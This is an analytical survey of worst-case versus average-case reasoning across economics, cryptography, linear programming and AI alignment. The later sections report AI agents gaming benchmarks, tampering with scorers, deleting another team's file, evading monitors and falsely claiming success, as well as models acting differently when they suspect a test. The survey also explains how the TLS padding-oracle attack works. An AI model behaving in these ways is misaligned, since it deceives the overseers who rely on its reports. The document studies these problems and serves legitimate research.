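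Carlier and Davidson also considered whether an AI system might harm its designers through an action they had not foreseen. Almost all principal–agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take, so they exclude this danger from the start and cannot be evidence against it. Carlier and Davidson described to the economist Daniel Garrett a principal who rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide and overlooks a chemical reaction that would reduce it but also kill everyone. Garrett replied that an economist could easily write a model of this, but that the disaster would follow immediately from its assumptions. People disagree about whether designers will overlook such actions, and the model would not help them decide.

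The literature has other gaps. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, and small changes in assumptions can change the results. Carlier and Davidson still thought such models could help estimate the rents AI systems might gain from ordinary work. These rents tend to be higher when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and lower when several agents compete for it.

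Carroll's model is a partial exception, since its principal does not know all of the agent's options. But the worst an unknown option can do in the model is produce nothing. If an unknown option could instead destroy property worth 1,000, then under Carroll's result the best contract would pay the agent a share of the amount by which output exceeds −1,000. The best share is about 15%, and it guarantees only that the principal's average loss will not exceed about 207. The principal would do better not to hire the agent, but that does not help someone who wants to use the agent safely.

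Researchers have since applied contracts directly to language models. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reviews several of these contract models, including one in which a costly auditor deters misbehavior and one in which the agent chooses how many tokens to spend on a task. It notes that a contract gives an agent an incentive only if the agent's behavior can respond to it, and proposes measuring whether it can instead of assuming so. This matters because the language models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not write better essays when a preferred outcome depended on winning.

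### Worst-case design in economics

Economists also use worst-case analysis, so it does not cleanly separate alignment theory from economics. In 1978, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro published a worst-case analysis of contracts in which the principal does not know how quickly the agent's cost of effort rises. They found that paying the agent half of the output guarantees the principal the largest possible fraction of what the principal could have earned with that knowledge.

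*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) surveys the later work and shows why economists wanted to rely less on probabilities. In one example, a seller has a single object and two possible buyers. Half the time the buyers value it equally, and otherwise their values are independent. The seller asks each buyer to report a value, then sells to whoever reports the higher value, at that price. Each buyer must also accept a side bet, winning 1 from the seller if the two reports match and losing 1 if they differ. An honest buyer breaks even on the bet on average, while a buyer who lies is practically certain to lose it. The seller therefore gets the full value of the object.

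This is the best possible result for the seller, but it depends on everyone knowing that the chance of equal values is exactly 50%. If the chance is really 40% and the buyers know this, each expects to lose 0.2 on the bet and has no reason to take part. Economists have therefore looked for rules that need less information, and some older rules already needed less. In the residency match, students can safely submit honest lists whatever the other students do.

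Arrow and Debreu's existence theorem needed no distribution of agents because it covers every economy that meets its conditions. Real households do not meet those conditions, so economists still chose the wrong class of economies, even without relying on probabilities.

Economists have recently applied worst-case analysis to AI as well. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a doctor who consults an AI system that may be either helpful or hostile. A risky treatment helps 40% of patients. The doctor gains 1 for each treated patient it helps, loses 1 for each treated patient it doesn't help, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. Without more information, the doctor treats nobody and gets 0.

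The doctor can also give the AI system a fact about each patient that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the system reports this honestly, so the doctor treats them and averages 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the system reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with the doctor's knowledge that 40% of patients need treatment. The doctor treats the whole larger group, helps nobody and averages −0.6.

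A doctor can limit the damage by revealing less. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment and the fact picks out 1% of all patients. A hostile system can then cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%, but a helpful system can improve treatment only for the same 1%. Fudenberg and Liang calculate which combinations of best and worst case are possible, and leave the choice among them to the designer. In the 40% example, sharing the fact is better than sharing nothing only if the doctor gives the worst case less than 40% of the weight. To choose that weight sensibly, the doctor needs some idea of how likely the AI system is to be hostile.

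## When worst-case results still depend on facts about real agents

Theorists who use worst-case guarantees still need some facts about real agents to choose the class a guarantee covers. They also need such facts when nobody is searching for flaws, and when a method might take too long to run.

### Inferring what an irrational person wants

An assistant might learn what its user wants by watching what the user does. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that people choose what they prefer, but people also make mistakes. A cautious theorist might therefore want a method that works however irrational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no such method exists.

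We can explain a person's behavior with a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, an explanation fits when p(R) = π. Suppose Priya orders chocolate cake whenever she can. She may like cake and choose well. She may hate cake and always choose what she likes least. Or she may want nothing in particular and order cake out of habit. All three explanations predict the same orders in every restaurant, so watching her longer would not show which is right. Any reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces π anyway.

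An assistant that accepts every planner can do little for Priya. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and the assistant can't tell which. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average, 1 less than the better action would give her. If it always chooses the same action, she could get 2 less than the better action would give her. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent in this position can never guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible loss.

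Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest description of everything Priya would do takes a million bits. Any explanation that fits needs at least about that many, since running its planner on its reward reproduces her behavior. "She wants to do exactly what she does" needs only a few more. An explanation that people would accept also has to say which of her choices are mistakes, which probably takes much more information, so preferring short explanations would favor the useless one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very few bits, so simplicity cannot distinguish what Priya wants from its opposite.

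The theorem about rewards needs almost no assumptions, because it covers every conceivable planner. The argument about simplicity needs a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also give informal arguments that the right explanation is long, and call this claim a conjecture.

People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. One might be that someone who complains about a choice probably regrets it. A language model can learn from text what people usually count as a mistake. This does not contradict the theorem, because complaints are also behavior, and somebody has to decide to treat them as evidence of what people want. The theorem is therefore a good reason to build in facts about people rather than give up on learning preferences.

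### Impossibility theorems about AI systems

Other impossibility results concern checking an AI system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, assume a judge already exists, meaning a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. They show that no verifier can correctly determine, for every program, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. As in Turing's proof, a program could run the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

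This result requires a verifier that works on arbitrary programs, including ones that may run forever. An ordinary neural network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so in principle someone could check every input. In practice there are far too many inputs to check. A 50-character message, at 8 bits per character, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹²⁰. Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge on each output instead, and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the network. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

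*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that alignment faces both problems that no algorithm can solve and problems that would take too long to solve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but denies that this provides general guarantees. That is correct, but developers need a guarantee about the system they are building, not about every program anyone could write. Turing's theorem did not rule out Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries, because each proof concerned particular programs and inputs up to a fixed size.

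Agreement between people and AI systems has its own impossibility result. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers agents that exchange messages until their estimates of how good an outcome is differ by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The agents are honest, cooperative and perfectly rational, but may start with different beliefs. For one person, one AI system and one task with D possible states, Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need grows no faster than

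D + 1/(ε²δ²)

If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the task, D is about a billion. By contrast, Scott Aaronson showed that when agents start with the same beliefs, the number of messages they need does not depend on D. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that no method can guarantee efficient agreement across exponentially many tasks or agents.

Some of Nayebi's figures are less informative. For agents with limited computing power, one calculation gives an upper bound with about 26 billion digits on how long a particular method could take, even when the task has only one possible state. Two agents who know that only one state is possible and score it the same way already agree, so the bound does not show that agreement is difficult.

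Nayebi lists conditions that would make agreement easier, such as fewer tasks, beliefs with a simple structure and similar starting beliefs. Training on human text may bring a model's starting beliefs close to people's, but researchers would have to study real models to find out.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) recommends reading impossibility theorems this way, as guides to which assumption to give up. Its main precedent is Arrow's theorem on combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow listed a few attractive conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator, and proved that no rule meets them all for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting fails when equal groups rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, as some of the raters in an earlier example did, because majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles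 never occur if everybody ranks the options by how close they are to a favorite point on a line from left to right. Whether voters or raters do rank options this way is an empirical question. Similarly, couples can make stable matching impossible, but Roth and Peranson found that such cases hardly mattered in real data.

Some theorems may not suggest a useful way around them, and *The Deterministic Horizon* concedes that such results would weaken its approach. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does suggest one, because a theorist can get around it by assuming something about how people make mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the theorist's proof may be correct but not apply to real people.

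### Security proofs and the attackers they leave out

Cryptographers have argued about this danger for twenty years. A security proof usually shows that anyone who could break a system, in a precisely defined sense, could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be very hard. The definition of a break specifies what attackers can see and do, so the proof covers only attackers who fit that definition.

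In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes examined several well-known proofs of this kind. They found that some agreed with common sense, but that there were convincing informal reasons to reject the conclusions of others. They argued that the theorem-proof style is "often of limited relevance" to this subject and often produces misleading papers. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) points out that systems with security proofs have been broken.

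One such case concerns SSL and its successor TLS, which protect the connection between a browser and a website. These protocols attached a tag to each message, so the receiver could detect changes, and then encrypted the message and the tag together. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that this order is secure with a common encryption method that works on fixed-size blocks. Real messages rarely fill the last block exactly, so programs add padding bytes whose value depends on how many there are. The proof did not cover padding, and in 2002 Serge Vaudenay described how an attacker could exploit it.

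With this method of encryption, flipping a bit in one encrypted block flips the matching bit of the next block when the server decrypts it. The attacker copies a block from someone else's message, puts an altered block before it and sends both to the server. If the server reports a padding error, the attacker tries different flips in the last byte of the altered block. If it reports a tag error instead, the padding was valid, so the last decrypted byte is almost certainly the value for the shortest padding. Undoing the flips gives the original byte. This takes at most 256 attempts per byte, or 4,096 for a block of 16 bytes, whereas guessing the whole block could take about 10³⁸. In 2003 Vaudenay and colleagues recovered an email password this way. The server encrypted its error messages, so the researchers distinguished the two errors by how long the server took to reply.

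Krawczyk's theorem was correct for attackers who cannot find out whether the padding is acceptable, but real attackers could find out. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes's later survey of their criticisms, lists this case under inadequate definitions, along with attacks that use side channels such as a device's power consumption.

Oded Goldreich, who helped found the theory of cryptography, replied angrily in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006). He called their claims "utterly wrong" and accused them of philosophical errors and misunderstanding 25 years of research. He began with a remark by an engineer, Isidor Goldreich, that a cabin can be built without foundations, but not a lasting building.

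In 2011, Kenneth Paterson and colleagues published a security proof for TLS that did include padding. Two years later, Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan showed that attackers could still recover text, because programs took slightly longer to process some messages than others. The 2018 version of TLS dropped this way of combining tags and encryption. Writing proofs made cryptographers state what attackers could do, which also showed later researchers where to look for gaps, but only attacks showed which gaps mattered. Alignment theorists can adopt the habit of writing precise definitions more easily than they can reproduce those years of attacks and repairs.

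### A rare model that always passes the test

Attackers look for gaps in a definition, so even a rare gap matters. Training is not a search for harmful models, as Shlegeris pointed out, but harmful models can still be more likely to pass a test.

Suppose one in a million of the models that training could produce is harmful, and developers keep only models that pass a demanding test. A harmful model always passes because it gives whatever answers will get it chosen. A sound model answers honestly but makes small mistakes, so it passes only once in 10,000 attempts. Out of a million models, the one harmful model and about 100 sound ones pass. About 1% of the models that pass are therefore harmful, which is 10,000 times the original share.

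In odds, the calculation is

harmful : sound after the test = (harmful : sound before) × (pass rate of harmful models / pass rate of sound models)

If developers add another test of the same kind, and passing one doesn't make a sound model more likely to pass the other, the odds rise by another factor of 10,000.

| Harmful models before testing | Harmful after one test | Harmful after two tests |
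|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 99% |
| 1 in a thousand | 91% | more than 99.99% |

A worst-case theorist would see the same problem in every row, since at least one harmful model can pass. This is a good reason to look for a test that no harmful model can pass, because its value would not depend on how common harmful models are. But if nobody finds one, developers have to choose between imperfect tests, and to do that they need to know how often each kind of model arises and passes.

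Selection of this kind already affects AI benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) evaluated 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without instructions against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. They got the other passes, 37.1% of the total, by cheating, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from a file in the testing system. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Someone who chose a model by its score would be selecting partly for successful cheating.

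### The simplex method

Worst-case results can also mislead people about how much time or computing power a method needs. The best-known example comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan when both the goal and the limits are simple sums. Suppose a workshop earns $30 from each table and $20 from each chair, and can make at most 3 tables and at most 4 pieces of furniture in total a day. The possible plans form a four-sided shape whose corners are no furniture, 3 tables, 3 tables with 1 chair, and 4 chairs.

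The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges as long as the result improves. It might start with no furniture, move to 3 tables, worth $90, and then to 3 tables and 1 chair, worth $110. The only other neighboring corner is 4 chairs, worth $80, so the method stops. Each additional product adds a dimension to the shape, and each additional limit can add a face.

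The simplex method usually needs only a few steps per constraint, even in very large problems. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a distorted cube on which Dantzig's version of the method visits every corner. With 50 variables, the cube has about 10¹⁵ corners, and visiting them all at a million per second would take over 35 years. Anyone who judged the method by its worst case would have rejected one of the most useful algorithms.

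Averaging over random problems gives a much better result, but real problems are not random lists of numbers. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a way to combine the two approaches, which they called smoothed analysis. An opponent chooses the worst possible problem A, and chance then changes its numbers slightly. The method's cost is

the maximum over A of E[T(A + σg)]

where T is the running time, g is random noise, σ is the size of the noise and E is the average over it. With no noise, this is the ordinary worst case. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed cost that grows only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem and of 1/σ.

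A simpler example shows why noise helps. Suppose a program takes a number between 0 and 1 and finishes in one step, except in an interval one billionth wide, where it needs a million steps. An opponent can choose a number in that interval. If random noise then shifts the number by up to 0.001 in either direction, the number has at most a 1 in 2 million chance of landing in the interval, and the program takes about 1.5 steps on average.

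This guarantee doesn't require specifying a complete distribution of problems, but it assumes that real problems contain this kind of noise. Many real problems contain exact zeros that never change, for instance because making a chair uses no glass. *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (Huiberts, 2026) describes a newer analysis that proves strong guarantees from assumptions found in the manuals of real software. The theory got closer to explaining the method's speed by using facts about how people run it.

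Smoothed analysis would help less against a deceptive AI system, because an opponent who can see the noise before choosing can still find the bad interval. Noise can also work against safety. If the safe designs are in the narrow interval, small errors in training will usually produce a design outside it.

### What the 2026 results imply

In the 1950s Warren Hirsch conjectured that any two corners of such a shape, with n faces in d dimensions, are at most n − d edges apart. The workshop's shape has four sides in two dimensions, so the limit is two edges, and no two of its corners are farther apart than that. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape whose two most distant corners were 5% farther apart than Hirsch's limit. That left the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says the distance is at most some polynomial in n and d.

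Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of this conjecture on November 24, 2026. There are shapes on which the shortest route between some corners grows faster than any polynomial. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, this rules out a polynomial-time simplex method that only visits exact corners. Even if such a method always chose the best next edge, it would sometimes need too many steps.

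Huiberts thinks the result has little practical relevance. The smallest shape in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Real software also slightly changes the limits or costs of a problem instead of following exact corners, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods that slightly change the limits run in polynomial time. The disproof therefore shows that a trick programmers had long used makes a provable difference in the worst case.

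OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms had been known since Leonid Khachiyan's work in 1979, but their number of steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm does not make the simplex method faster or explain why that method already works well. It cannot simply walk from corner to corner, as in the traditional picture of the simplex method, because the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture rules out a strongly polynomial algorithm of that kind.

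In alignment theory, Kosoy and Pathak proved that some worst-case learning problems are NP-hard, but this does not show that a real AI system will meet the hard cases, or that a slightly different method would fail too. Still, good average performance is less reassuring for AI systems than for linear programming, because a rare slow case of linear programming usually just causes a delay, while a rare failure of an AI system could do far more damage.

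### Measuring the agents people use

Capable AI agents are now common, and researchers regularly compare their behavior. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The company has tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

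These rates differ by a factor of nearly 80, so a theorist who wants a realistic distribution of agents also has to know how much people use each one. If GPT-6.2 Astra did 90% of all tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash did 10%, the average rate would be 7%. If each did half, it would be about 32%. The three Google models also differ widely, so one new release can make an estimate out of date.

A model's cheating rate also depends on its task, its instructions and the people checking it. Kouremetis cites earlier audits of cybersecurity tests that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts, compared with 37.1% of successful attempts in the new study. Strict instructions and warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more after being told not to.

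Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In November 2026 OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than its other recent models, and said that this makes behavior in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 90% of test runs but only 10% of real ones, researchers will measure a cheating rate of 1%, while the rate in real use will be 9%. Asking the model whether it cheated may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

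Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of sessions, there was a severe case of an agent evading a monitor, and in about 2% there was a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These figures exclude any cases the researchers failed to notice, and they cover only users whose sessions were available to study.

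Average-case theory can now start from data, at least for common kinds of misbehavior. Suppose undetected cheating on a task costs $50, and a $2 check always prevents the loss. Checking is then worthwhile if the agent cheats on more than 4% of tasks. At the rates Gray Swan measured, checking is worthwhile for Gemini 4 Neon's work but not for GPT-6.2 Astra's. A user who does not know which model did the work can assume the worst measured rate and check everything.

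Measurements also help worst-case theorists choose which classes of agents to prove theorems about. One confirmed case of an agent evading its monitor shows that a theorem about agents that never do so leaves out some real agents, but no number of runs without evasion can show that such agents do not exist. This limits how far data can replace a guarantee when the stakes are high. If cheating could cost $1 million instead of $50, checking would be worthwhile for any model that cheats more than once in 500,000 cases, and a test with 25 scenarios cannot show that a model cheats less often than that.
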